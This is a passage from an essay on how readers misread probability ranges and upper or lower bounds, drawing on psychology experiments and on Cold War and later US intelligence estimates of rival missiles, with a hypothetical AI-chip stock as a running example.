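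These studies are the nearest thing to evidence about officials, because some of the participants use such forecasts in their work. They show that professionals can mistake likelihood for size when reading probabilities on a coloured map. A minister might well make the same mistake with an intelligence map that shaded sites by the probability that they held advanced chips, and think that the darkest sites held the most chips. The studies did not give participants a range with two ends, so they did not test whether professionals would mistake the top of a printed range for its centre.

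### Does a wide range look careful or ignorant?

The width of a range can also affect how much readers trust the analyst. People may give narrow ranges to be informative, and they may also assume that someone who gives one knows more.

Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, tested this with 923 people in five experiments. Two imaginary teams of scientists forecast the same rise in temperature or sea level, but one team gave a wider interval. When asked which forecast conveyed more uncertainty, most participants chose the wide one. The wide forecast was also more likely to be correct, since it covered everything in the narrow one and more. But only about 40% chose it when asked which was more likely to be correct. In the four experiments that allowed a neutral answer, 45% of all responses treated the narrow interval as more certain and 26%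 treated the wide one as more certain.

In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo and asked how natural, logical and appealing they found each. The students preferred the idea that a wide interval means uncertainty, but by only 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Those who scored higher on tests of numeracy and reflection tended to find both ideas more intuitive.

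A stated probability can reverse the impression that a narrower range means more certainty. In one experiment in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 88% of participants thought that a geologist who gave a narrow range was more certain than a colleague who gave a wide one. In another, the narrow range came with a probability of 50% and the wide one with 90%, and 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. An analyst who widens a range to correct for overconfidence therefore has good reason to print the probability next to it, because readers may otherwise conclude that the analyst has become less reliable.

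### The boundary effect

People judge ranges differently once the true value is known. Teigen and colleagues asked participants to rate forecasts after a flood or an eruption, from 1 for "completely wrong" to 7 for "completely correct". In one experiment, with 248 American participants, geologist A gave a 50% probability that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 kilometres, and geologist B gave a 90% probability that it would extend 2 to 9. These forecasts are compatible, since one expert could derive both from the same distribution. The water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 kilometres, depending on the version, which was always outside A's range but within B's. Participants gave B an average rating of 6.06 and A an average of 3.17, although A had claimed only an even chance of being right.

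In an experiment with 170 Norwegian students, one version of a forecast gave a range of 2 to 8 kilometres, with 5 as the most likely value, and another gave 5 to 7, with 6 as the most likely. The water reached 8 kilometres. The students rated the first forecast, whose range included the outcome, as more correct, even though the second had the closer central value. More numerate students were no less subject to this effect, and in some conditions they were especially willing to give a wide range full credit for containing the outcome.

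Teigen and colleagues also compared a range with a single figure. One hydrologist predicted that a lake would most likely rise by 40 centimetres, and another that it would most likely rise by 20 to 60. Participants rated the single forecast lower at each step as the actual rise went from 40 to 50, 60 and 70. They rated the range about the same from 40 to 60 and lower only at 70. Their trust in the second hydrologist followed the same pattern.

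This sharp change at the edge of a range is called the "boundary effect". If captured records later showed that the rival had 390,000 chips, most readers would say that the estimate of 25,000 to 400,000 had been right, but if the records showed 410,000, they would say it had been wrong. The two results are almost equally surprising under the analyst's own distribution, which gives about a 5% chance of a stock at least that large in each case. Either should prompt the analyst to ask why the median was so far off.

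The effect also gives analysts conflicting incentives. A narrow range looks more expert before the event, and 87% of participants in the first experiment thought the geologist who gave one was using more advanced models. After the event, a wide range is more likely to look correct, so an analyst who expects an inquiry may prefer a range too wide to be useful for planning.

It would be unfair to call the participants irrational for this, because researchers score calibration in the same way, counting every value inside an interval as a hit. People also do not always favour the range that contains the truth. Yaniv and Foster, whom Teigen and colleagues discuss, told people that Chicago and New York are 713 miles apart and offered two earlier estimates, "730–780" and "700–1500". About 90% preferred the narrow one, which was wrong but much more useful. However, they were choosing the estimate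 they preferred, whereas the flood participants were judging which estimate was correct.

The boundary effect is also only weak evidence that people expect values near the top of a range. Someone may judge a forecast fully correct when the outcome falls at its upper limit, even if they had thought that outcome unlikely.

### Would an official take 400,000 for the middle?

These experiments don't support a general rule that readers take the top of a range for its centre. The participants in the bracket experiments who came closest to doing so chose the upper bound for the daytime high but the lower bound for the night-time low. They were matching each number to something they expected to find in a weather forecast.

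A capability estimate has no daily high and low, so the figure of 36% can't be carried over to it. But readers might mistake its range for another familiar pair of values. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and a reader who knows this could take "1,000 to 1,500 kilometres" as the distances with a heavy and a light warhead, when the analyst was uncertain about one distance. If a rival's chip stock is growing fast, "25,000 to 400,000" could look like this year's total and next year's. These readings are plausible, but none of the experiments tested them.

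Many capability estimates are also given in sentences, the format in which the temperature error almost vanished, but people misread probabilities stated in sentences too. The review cites work by Fleischhut and colleagues, who gave Germans a forecast with a 30% chance of rain. Most thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

A better-supported worry is that readers will picture a symmetrical distribution and so mistake the midpoint of a lopsided range for its median. This is still partly an inference, because Rinne and Mazzocco used a symmetrical quantity, for which the midpoint is the right answer. No participant in these experiments had to find the middle of a range whose median was a quarter of its upper bound.

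Researchers could easily test officials directly. They could give one group the bare range for the chip stock, another the range with its median, and a third the same information as a chart, then ask each group what the estimate means and which number is most likely. The order of the questions matters. Savelli and Joslyn discovered the deterministic construal error by accident, when they asked about the temperature itself, and they point out that most studies can't detect it because they tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty. Each official should also see only one format, since understanding one will affect how they read the next. To separate misreading from motive, the researchers would need to ask officials what they wanted the answer to be, preferably before showing them the estimate.

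## What do readers make of "up to", "could" and "at most"?

The ranges in those experiments all had two ends, but officials often see only one number, as in "the rival could have 400,000 chips" or "the rival has at most 400,000 chips". An analyst whose interval is 25,000 to 400,000, with a median of 100,000, could defend either sentence. Both omit the median, and only the words "could" and "at most" indicate that 400,000 is the top of the interval.

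### From "possible" to an even chance

Psychologists study such words with a completion task. Participants see a chart of how long 100 laptop batteries lasted, with times from 1.5 to 3.5 hours and a peak at 2.5, and then fill in a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". They usually choose 3.5 hours, although only 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. For "certain" they usually choose 1.5 hours, and for "unlikely" a time longer than any battery lasted. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) lists earlier studies that found this tendency, called the extremity effect, in British, American and Norwegian samples, whether the distribution was shown as a graph, a table or text. People who were good with numbers showed it as much as everyone else.

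People who see "possible" without a distribution typically take it to mean a probability of about 50%. A writer who has seen the whole distribution, however, uses "possible" for its highest value, so a reader who has only the sentence gives that value a much higher probability than the writer's evidence supports.

A speaker who uses "could" for the top of a range hasn't said anything false. When Juanchich and colleagues showed 86 people the battery chart, 84% accepted "It is possible that a Comfor battery will last 3.5 hours" as correct, while only 24% accepted the same sentence with "very likely". But suppose an analyst writes that the rival could have 400,000 chips, meaning a 5% chance of a stock at least that large. An official who hasn't seen the range might read this as an even chance, and so take the top of the range for its middle.

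Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?* (2017), looked for the effect in climate predictions. In four experiments, participants saw a distribution of projected sea-level rises, picked a value to complete a prediction, and then judged how likely that rise was. They chose extreme values for 59% of the predictions made in words. Participants called a rise of 45 cm "possible", though it appeared in about 10% of the projections, and then gave it a 50% chance. The same people chose the values and judged their likelihood, so the gap can't be due only to listeners lacking information that the speaker had. Participants' beliefs about climate change did not predict who chose extreme values. Adding a numerical probability to the word reduced the preference for extremes when the probability was low or medium. However, no format consistently closed the gap between how often a rise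 appeared and how likely people thought it was.

One objection is that the sea will rise only once, so a share of model projections isn't strictly the probability of a given rise. Juanchich and Sirota accept this but argue that projections are the best benchmark available. Another objection is that participants may have been thinking of "at least" the stated value. That would explain the results for "certain", because every battery lasted at least 1.5 hours, but not for "possible", because the chance of reaching or exceeding the top value is still only about 10%.

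The value speakers choose also depends on their audience. In one of the earlier studies, participants quoted the highest possible rent to someone letting a flat and the lowest to someone looking for one. An analyst briefing a missile-defence office might likewise give a missile's longest possible range, because that is the range the office worries about.

### When speakers choose their own words

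In most of this research, the experimenter supplied the word. Juanchich and colleagues instead asked 114 British adults to complete "It is ... that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for ... hours" with any word and any number. Only 15% gave an extreme value. Most gave the middle value, which was also the most common battery life, and described it as "likely", "expected" or "probable". "Possible" appeared in 4% of the sentences. The researchers discarded more than a quarter of the sentences as nonsensical. However, two more experiments, in which participants chose from lists, gave similar results. Between 6% and 23% picked an extreme value, depending on the experiment and the scenario.

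One of these experiments used skewed distributions, in which the most common value (the mode) differed from the median. About two thirds of participants chose the mode, and only about one in seven chose the median. An analyst who avoids "could" and gives a "likely" figure for the chip stock might therefore report the mode, which is about half the median.

Participants still overestimated the likelihood of the value they had chosen. In the first experiment they gave it a 64% chance on average, about twice its share of the chart. Juanchich and colleagues checked whether people had meant the number as a bound, which would make the high probabilities reasonable. They asked 91 people what someone meant by saying that a battery would likely last 2.5 hours, and 70% chose "about 2.5 hours", 21% "at least" and 9% "at most". For jeans that would likely shrink by 1 cm, 84% chose "about". Those who read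 the number as a bound did not give reliably higher probabilities.

The wording of the question seems to matter more. In another experiment, participants who predicted only the most common interval overestimated its probability by about 40 percentage points, but they were almost exactly right when asked how many of the tested items fell in that interval.

These results show that the extremity effect depends on particular words, since people have no general preference for extreme values. How much it distorts capability estimates therefore depends on how often analysts write "could" and "possible". Analysts have reason to use these words when describing what a rival is able to do, and American estimates of foreign missiles have used "could" as a separate standard. The finding that few people read a number as a bound comes from sentences with "likely" and may not hold for "could".

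### A window advertisement

Upper bounds attract attention. Juanchich and colleagues asked 93 people to imagine buying a laptop and rank three statements about its battery. Participants ranked "up to 3.5 hours" as the most interesting more often than "2.5 hours on average" or "at least 1.5 hours", though not as the most useful. Advertisers know that upper bounds attract attention. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, paid for a study of how buyers interpret "up to".

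In the experiment described in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012), interviewers in shopping malls in five parts of the United States showed each of 360 home owners one of three versions of a printed advertisement. The first claimed that the windows were proven to save "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The second claimed 47%, without "up to". The third kept "up to 47%" and added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. The interviewers took the advertisement away before asking any questions. Hastak and Murphy analyzed answers only from the 344 people who could identify the product and brand. They calculated nearly all percentages out of everyone in this group who saw a given version, including people who skipped the question because of an earlier answer.

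| Response | "Up to 47%" (114 people) | "47%" (115) | "Up to 47%", average 25% (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question: it promised 47% | 36.0% | 47.8% | 27.0% |
| Open question: it promised up to 47% | 21.9% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Open question: it mentioned 25% | 0% | 0% | 15.7% |
| Asked how much: 47% | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Asked how much: up to 47% | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Asked how much: 25% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 26.1% |
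| It implied that half or more of users save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| It implied that all or almost all do | 28.1% | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| Own opinion: half or more save about 47% | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| Own opinion: all or almost all do | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Own estimate of the average saving: 45–50% | 40.4% | 39.1% | 26.1% |
| Own estimate of the average saving: 25% | 6.2% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
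| Mean of these estimates | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

When asked how much the advertisement promised, 45.6% of people who saw "up to 47%" answered 47% without "up to", compared with 58.3% of those who saw the plain claim. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, which would have required a gap of about 13 points with groups of this size. "Up to" may have helped a little, but the study was too small to tell.

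Seeing "up to" did not seem to change what people believed. About two in five put the average saving at 45–50% whether or not they had seen the words. This is fairly direct evidence that many ordinary readers read a maximum as a typical value. Some people remembered an "up to" that wasn't there, perhaps because they expect it in advertisements.

Disclosing the average saving had mixed effects. The share of people who put it at 45–50% fell significantly, from 40.4% to 26.1%, and the share who believed all or almost all users would save about 47% fell by half, also a significant change. But the share who thought half or more of users would save about 47% barely changed, and neither did the mean estimate. Since more people answered 25% and fewer answered 45–50%, the remaining answers must have been higher than in the group that saw only "up to 47%". Hastak and Murphy do not explain why.

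Many people missed the box. Only 30 of the 115 remembered it and recalled the average of 25%. Even among these 30, 43% thought the advertisement implied that half or more of users would save about 47%, and the share among the others was similar, at 47%. The 30 were much less likely to think it implied that saving for all or almost all users (7% against 27%). Readers can apparently remember the average and still give the more prominent number too much weight.

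About 60% of people in every group also believed the company had tests to support its claim. Correcting for people who agree with almost any statement lowered the overall figure to 45.8%.

### Forgetting the qualifier

Officials often act on an estimate some time after reading it, or pass it on from memory. Pearson (2018), in *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory*, tested what readers remember after a short delay. American participants read climate forecasts in which a scientist said an outcome was, for example, "more than 60%" or "less than 60%" likely. They then filled in questionnaires about their views, which took about four minutes on average in the first study, and rated the forecasts before trying to recall them.

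In the first study, between 40% and 63% of participants remembered the number, depending on the forecast. Only 4 of the 101 remembered "more than" or "less than" for one forecast, and 7 for the other. In the second study, 10 of the 92 remembered these words for one forecast, and 6 for the other. Pearson had expected the opposite, because other research suggests that people remember the gist of a risk longer than its exact figure.

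Participants had to fill a gap in a sentence, and some may have remembered the qualifier but not bothered to write it, so Pearson added a recognition task to the second study. Of the 48 people who had read "more than 70%" in a forecast about polar bears, 30 chose an option with "about" and only 12 chose one with "more than". Among people who had read "less than", 28 of 44 recognised it in the polar bear forecast, but only 18 of 48 did in a forecast about temperature. The number that people recalled did not depend on which qualifier they had read.

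Juanchich and Sirota advise forecasters to state whether a figure is a minimum or a maximum. The advice is sound, but the window advertisement did this and many people still reported a plain 47%. If an official reads "at most 400,000 chips" and tells a colleague "400,000", the colleague cannot tell that the figure was a maximum.

### Floors can mislead downwards

A lower bound can also lose its qualifier, which can lead people to underestimate a quantity rather than overestimate it. Juanchich and Sirota imagine that Paul reads that the smallest projected rise in sea level is 5 cm, and tells his friend Simon that a rise of 5 cm is certain. Paul means at least 5 cm, but Simon may think the sea will rise by only 5 cm, and buy a house on the seafront.

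Teigen and Juanchich, in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, asked people how they understood a climate scientist's prediction that the sea level would rise by 50 cm. The share who took this to mean at least 50 cm was 16%, rising to 31% when the scientist said "it is certain" that this would happen. The added phrase made people more likely to read the figure as a minimum, but most still took it to mean "about" or "exactly" 50 cm.

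The kind of quantity also made a difference. Another experiment included the distance between two towns and the distance an aeroplane could fly without refuelling. With "it is certain", 10% of participants read the stated distance between the towns as a minimum, compared with 32% for the aeroplane's range. An aeroplane that can fly 2,000 miles can also fly 1,500, while the distance between two towns is fixed. Missile ranges resemble the aeroplane's, so readers may be somewhat better at recognising a minimum in a missile's range than in an estimate of a stock. Even for the aeroplane, 61% chose "around" or "exactly".

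If the median estimate is 100,000 chips, an analyst who writes "it is certain that the rival has 25,000 chips" may thus leave many readers believing a quarter of the median, while one who writes "the rival could have 400,000" may leave them believing four times the median. Readers may be adopting whichever number the analyst gives rather than exaggerating capabilities in general, and analysts who worry about surprise are more likely to give the upper number.

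### What the choice of bound suggests

"At least 25,000" and "at most 400,000" can describe the same estimate, but a minimum suggests that the quantity is large and a maximum suggests that it is small, even though the maximum is the higher number. In a study by Teigen and others that Pearson describes, participants had to discourage someone from buying an item, and almost all chose to describe its price as "more than 600" Norwegian kroner rather than "less than 900".

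Hohle and Teigen, whose work Pearson also summarises, found the same with probabilities. Participants thought an expert who gave an event an "over 50%" chance expected it to happen, and an expert who gave it an "under 70%" chance did not expect it to. Yet on average they took "over 50%" to mean about 52% and "under 70%" to mean about 57%. Pearson's own participants found forecasts that used "more than" more credible than forecasts that used "less than".

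If the official reads "at most 400,000 chips", he or she may therefore wrongly remember 400,000 as the size of the stock and wrongly conclude that the analyst isn't worried about it. An American official's estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025 could be misread in the same ways. "Up to 400,000" gives the same limit but probably sounds more alarming, though none of these experiments compared the two phrases directly.

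Readers also infer that the true value is close to the bound. They take "over 50%" to mean only two or three points above 50%. This is sensible in ordinary conversation, where listeners assume that the speaker has given the most informative bound available. A friend who knew that a ticket cost £90 wouldn't say that it cost more than £20.

An official who reads "at most 400,000" reasonably assumes that the analyst chose that number because it was close to the truth. This inference fails when a physical limit, such as the rival's power supply, determines the bound. In that case, the analyst chose 400,000 because the evidence ruled out anything higher.

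### Applying this to intelligence briefings

A shopper has little reason to study the wording of an advertisement, while an official reading an estimate can reread the sentence or ask the analyst what "could" means. Shoppers also expect sellers to exaggerate, which may be why their mean estimate of the saving was about 37%, below the ceiling of 47%. An official who trusts the analyst may discount the ceiling less.

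The two ceilings also differ in kind. "Up to 47%" covers many households, so a shopper who misreads it is wrong about how common the best case is. An official who misread "up to 400,000 chips" would be wrong about whether that figure is true at all, because it describes a single stock of unknown size.

Most of the research on verbal probabilities also comes from a small group of collaborators. Teigen or Juanchich took part in much of it, and Pearson's supervisor has worked with both. Other researchers have replicated the extremity effect, but participants are still typically members of the public making predictions about batteries or jeans.

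Many agencies define probability words for their officials. Juanchich and colleagues point out that such definitions, including NATO's, assume an event that either happens or doesn't, so they don't specify which of many possible values a word refers to. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100% and "unlikely" as 0–33%. Its scale doesn't include "possible", although Juanchich and Sirota note that its reports often use the word.

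## Did governments read estimates of rival weapons by their highest figure?

Few experiments on ranges have involved senior officials, so most of the evidence on how governments read them is historical. The best-documented case is the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. An inflated figure can reach an official because the analysts' whole range is too high, because an agency is pressing its own number, or because the official takes the top of a range for its centre. Only the last is a misreading, so an inflated figure alone does not show that a government mistook the worst case for the truth, though people often cite the missile gap as an example of this.

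### Six estimates and four launchers

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. Any agency that disagrees can state its own view in a footnote. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints two accounts of the estimates of Soviet ICBMs, an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. In the table below, the figures for 1957 and 1958 come from Kaplan and the launcher counts from Parkinson and Potter. The agencies' separate figures for August 1960 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the other ranges come from the declassified estimates.

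| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected | Dissents | What people outside the agencies heard | Launchers later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or of 1961 with a crash programme | None | Soviet boasts, and alarm after the first satellite launch | 38 in mid-1962, 91 in mid-1963 |
| 1958 | 100 by 1959 or 1960, 500 by 1961 or 1962 | None | Secretary of Defense, 1959: the Soviets "could" have three times as many missiles | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
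| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | Army and Navy near the bottom; State, Joint Staff and Air Force near the top | New Secretary of Defense, January 1960: no missile gap | 4 in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | No agreed range; CIA 150 in mid-1961 | Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200 | Senate critics knew mainly the Air Force figures | 4 in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 | Army and Navy "a few", State 75–125, Air Force at least 120 | A newspaper columnist later gave the old maximum as about 200 | 4 in mid-1961 |
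| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time | Air Force about 50 | The same columnist: "well under 50" | 4 in mid-1961 |

Mistaking the top of a range for its middle could explain very little of this overestimate. In February 1960 the range had a midpoint of 170 launchers and a top of 200, so the mistake would have added 18% to a midpoint that was already more than 40 times the true figure. In June 1961 it would have added a third to a midpoint that was about 19 times too high.

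According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM, the SS-6, on only four launchers at one site. That count excludes launchers at the test range, whereas the September 1961 range of 10 to 25 allowed for some of them. The 1961 estimate was therefore closer to the truth than the table suggests, but the difference is far too small to make the earlier estimates accurate.

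### How 500 bombers became 500 missiles

Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union meant to destroy a long list of targets in the United States, and US targeting studies suggested that this would take about 500 intercontinental bombers. At an air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, and Air Force intelligence reasoned that about twice as many must exist. It also assumed that the factory built them in batches of ten and ran two shifts, and that a second plant would soon start building them too.

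CIA economists under Edward Proctor checked the bomber estimate using the planes' tail numbers, much as analysts in London had used the markings on German tyres. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, which meant there were about half as many bombers as estimated. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh its other evidence.

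The dispute ended when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and then launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The agencies dropped the high bomber forecast. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. The CIA accepted that number. The first error was therefore in the estimate itself, and even an official who read it correctly would have expected hundreds of missiles.

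By the summer of 1958 the agencies had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, which made the forecast of 500 missiles in three or four years hard to believe. Convair, which made America's Atlas ICBM, had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. Convair's Thomas Lanphier told Senator Stuart Symington, a leading Democratic critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy, that the agencies had undercounted the Soviet tests. An interagency committee chaired by an Air Force colonel looked for the extra tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

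### From "could" to "probably"

In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". He doesn't seem to have exaggerated what his analysts told him. The agencies were then forecasting 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, and the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960, a ratio of about four to one, though McElroy may have had other dates in mind.

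His successor, Thomas Gates, told a closed hearing in January 1960 that there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies had switched from asking what the Soviets could build to asking what they intended to build. Many senators were suspicious. A week later Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by promising to find out why "the yardstick for measuring this threat" had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, insisted that new evidence had also played a part, including the slow pace of Soviet tests.

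The unit had also changed, so the old and new headline figures were not directly comparable. Earlier estimates counted missiles, while the new one focused on launchers, because a missile can't be fired without one. For mid-1961 the agencies expected 175 to 270 missiles but only 140 to 200 launchers.

The text of that estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, gives no probability for its range of 140 to 200. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end assumed the output of one factory and the high end that of two. The agencies then said which end they preferred. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 185, which was inside the range, and it disagreed mainly about later years. It expected 640 launchers by mid-1963, when the other agencies expected 350 to 450, because it believed that the Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority and not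 just a strong deterrent.

Six months later the agencies could no longer agree on a range. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* lists three "illustrative" Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and each agency chose the one it thought most likely. The agencies had tried to calculate how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy America's bomber bases, but the results depended too heavily on the assumptions to be reliable. Army intelligence objected that the other agencies were treating a lack of evidence for deployment as merely insufficient evidence, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

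The lack of evidence was striking by then. One working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers. The Air Force thought the agencies were looking in the wrong places, and spy planes had indeed not covered much of the country.

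The Air Force's and the CIA's figures implied much the same danger. Under the CIA's estimate, the Soviets could severely damage most of America's bomber bases by late 1961, and under the Air Force's they could do so by the middle of that year. Under the Army and Navy's estimate, they could destroy cities in 1961 but posed no such threat to the bases. Ignoring this lowest figure was therefore the mistake that mattered most for policy. Kaplan says few people in the CIA or the Air Force took it seriously, partly because the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. The Army and Navy did have a motive to estimate low, just as the Air Force had a motive to estimate high, but their figure was closer to the truth.

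### Correcting for what nobody had seen

Much of the range in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) came from allowing for hidden missiles. The CIA had reasonably good evidence of two to four launch complexes, but estimated that 10 to 15 existed, with 50 to 100 launchers between them. It said that the figure depended on its sense of the programme's tempo and on how much it had probably missed. The estimate works out at five to seven launchers per complex. At that rate, counting only the two to four complexes would have given roughly 10 to 27 launchers, almost exactly the range that the agencies adopted in September.

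Allowing for missed sites was reasonable, because Soviet secrecy was intense and there were few photographs. But the allowance made the figure about four or five times what the evidence supported, and the estimate listed the result as the "probable" force.

Some agencies also raised their forecasts out of caution. In 1960 Army intelligence believed that the Soviets had only an emergency ability to fire a few ICBMs, yet thought it "prudent" for planning to assume that a first operational force existed. In June 1961 the Army and Navy, the most accurate agencies, put the current force at no more than a few launchers, but considered it "prudent and reasonable" to expect that it might grow about as fast as the other agencies said. This caution may have been reasonable for planning, but it made their forecast less accurate. They predicted 50 to 100 launchers for mid-1962, and the Soviets had 38.

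Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, wanted the estimate to state the probable Soviet force separately from the largest possible one. He put the probable force in mid-1961 at 75 to 125 ICBMs, and "the largest ICBM force" that the Soviets could have at 200. Both estimates were much too high, but readers could tell the most likely figures from the maximum, which they could not do with the February 1960 range.

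By September 1961, satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported that Khrushchev's missile boasts were a bluff. The agencies also explained their range better. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The lower figure assumes that the Soviets could fire only from the test range and perhaps one other site, and the higher figure allows for a few undetected complexes.

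The drafters built their forecast for mid-1963 in the same way. For the low end, they added eight complexes of eight launchers each to a starting figure of 10, which gives 74. For the high end, they added twelve such complexes to 25, which gives 121. They rounded the range to 75 to 125, while the Air Force forecast 250. The actual number was 91. The agencies' earlier forecasts for the same date had been 350 to 450 and then 150 to 300, so the range improved once analysts could build it from sites they had seen.

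### The British comparison

British and American intelligence worked from very similar evidence because they shared much of what they collected, yet British estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. The evidence alone is therefore unlikely to explain the high American estimates. The two countries made different assumptions about what the Soviet Union was trying to do and how it would do it, and those assumptions largely determined their estimates where direct evidence was scarce.

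The British method was not necessarily better. For most of the period, British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, were relatively poor. The Americans did well on medium-range missiles, at least by 1961. In June they estimated 250 to 300 launchers, and they kept that estimate in September, when new evidence led them to cut their ICBM figure sharply. An assumption that happens to suit one weapon can be wrong for another, and neither country could have known in advance which of its assumptions would hold.

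A better understanding of ranges would not have settled the disagreement within Washington either. The American agencies contributed to the same documents, yet their figures for mid-1961 ran from "a few" to "at least 120". Their evidence differed slightly, because the Air Force was slow to share a closely held list of suspected sites, but they disagreed mainly about Soviet aims.

### Who saw which figure

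The people who most clearly relied on the highest figure never saw the range. Kaplan writes that Symington and most other Senate Democrats heard only the Air Force's estimates. They also didn't know about the spy-plane flights that made Eisenhower more confident. When Dulles or Eisenhower denied that there would be a gap, the senators concluded that the administration was deceived or dishonest.

After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and nearly all of RAND's figures came from the Air Force. RAND analysts had read that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. To allow for error, they tested whether their conclusions would hold with only 250 or 150, and believed they were being cautious. But the national estimates, which they couldn't see, included some agencies' prediction of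 50, a third of the lowest number RAND tested.

These readers took the top of the range as the central estimate because someone else had passed on only that number, not because they misread the range. An experiment on how people interpret "140 to 200" would not detect this, because all the participants would see both numbers.

Eisenhower, the most senior reader of the estimates, had them in full and did not accept the highest figures. He asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the Soviet bombers in earlier forecasts had not appeared. Goodpaster reported that those forecasts had relied on a second factory that was never built, and Eisenhower felt justified in resisting the new scare. This is only one case, and Eisenhower had commanded armies and was used to intelligence reports.

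In March 1961, under his successor, a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *NIE 11-8-61* (1961), passed on the Secretary of Defense's wish for "the narrowest possible range of estimates" that the data would reasonably support. This request was sensible if it led to more collection and analysis, but it could also have encouraged analysts to give too narrow a range. The range they gave in June did not include the true figure.

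The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicize the missile gap, was careful to present the figures as ceilings when he leaked the September estimate. He wrote that the "maximum" number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50, but he gave no central value.

### The 1999 estimate returns to "could"

American intelligence later moved in the opposite direction. In 1995 the agencies judged that no country other than the established nuclear powers would develop or acquire a missile capable of reaching the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Critics in Congress found this complacent. A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former Secretary of Defense, reported in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with such a missile within about five years of deciding to do so. It warned that the United States might not know when they had decided.

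On 31 August North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but it had a third stage that American analysts had not expected, which made the commission look far-sighted.

The next major estimate, in September 1999, looked ahead to 2015. The agencies now gave separate judgements of which missiles a country could develop and which it was likely to develop. They also began to count missiles that could reach any part of the United States, including Alaska and Hawaii, and to date a threat from the first flight test instead of from deployment. All three changes could make a threat appear earlier or larger even if nothing had happened in the rival's programme.

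Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the new standards had created much of the apparent increase in the threat. He and other critics complained that an estimate of what "could" happen presented the worst case almost as a forecast. Some intelligence analysts agreed, and the published summary recorded their worry that the prominence of "could" gave too much credence to implausible missiles. The research on "possible" and "could" suggests the worry was reasonable.

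The agencies' defence was also reasonable. Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer in charge of the estimate, said that officials needed both kinds of judgement. A missile defence takes many years to build, while a secretive state may flight-test a missile once or not at all before deploying it. If analysts had to wait until a missile was "likely" before warning officials, the warning might come too late. The estimate also kept the two kinds of judgement separate, as Hilsman had wanted in 1961.

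Later events complicate the criticism. The agencies judged that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in 2012 and first tested an ICBM in July 2017, so that forecast was roughly right but a little early. Iran had tested no ICBM by the end of 2015, and the American-led invasion of 2003 ended any prospect of an Iraqi one. The agencies therefore misjudged what was probable for Iran, and even a reader who ignored every "could" would have been misled. Thinking about the worst case may have raised the analysts' estimate of the likely one, but the text alone can't show that it did.

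### When the highest figure was too low

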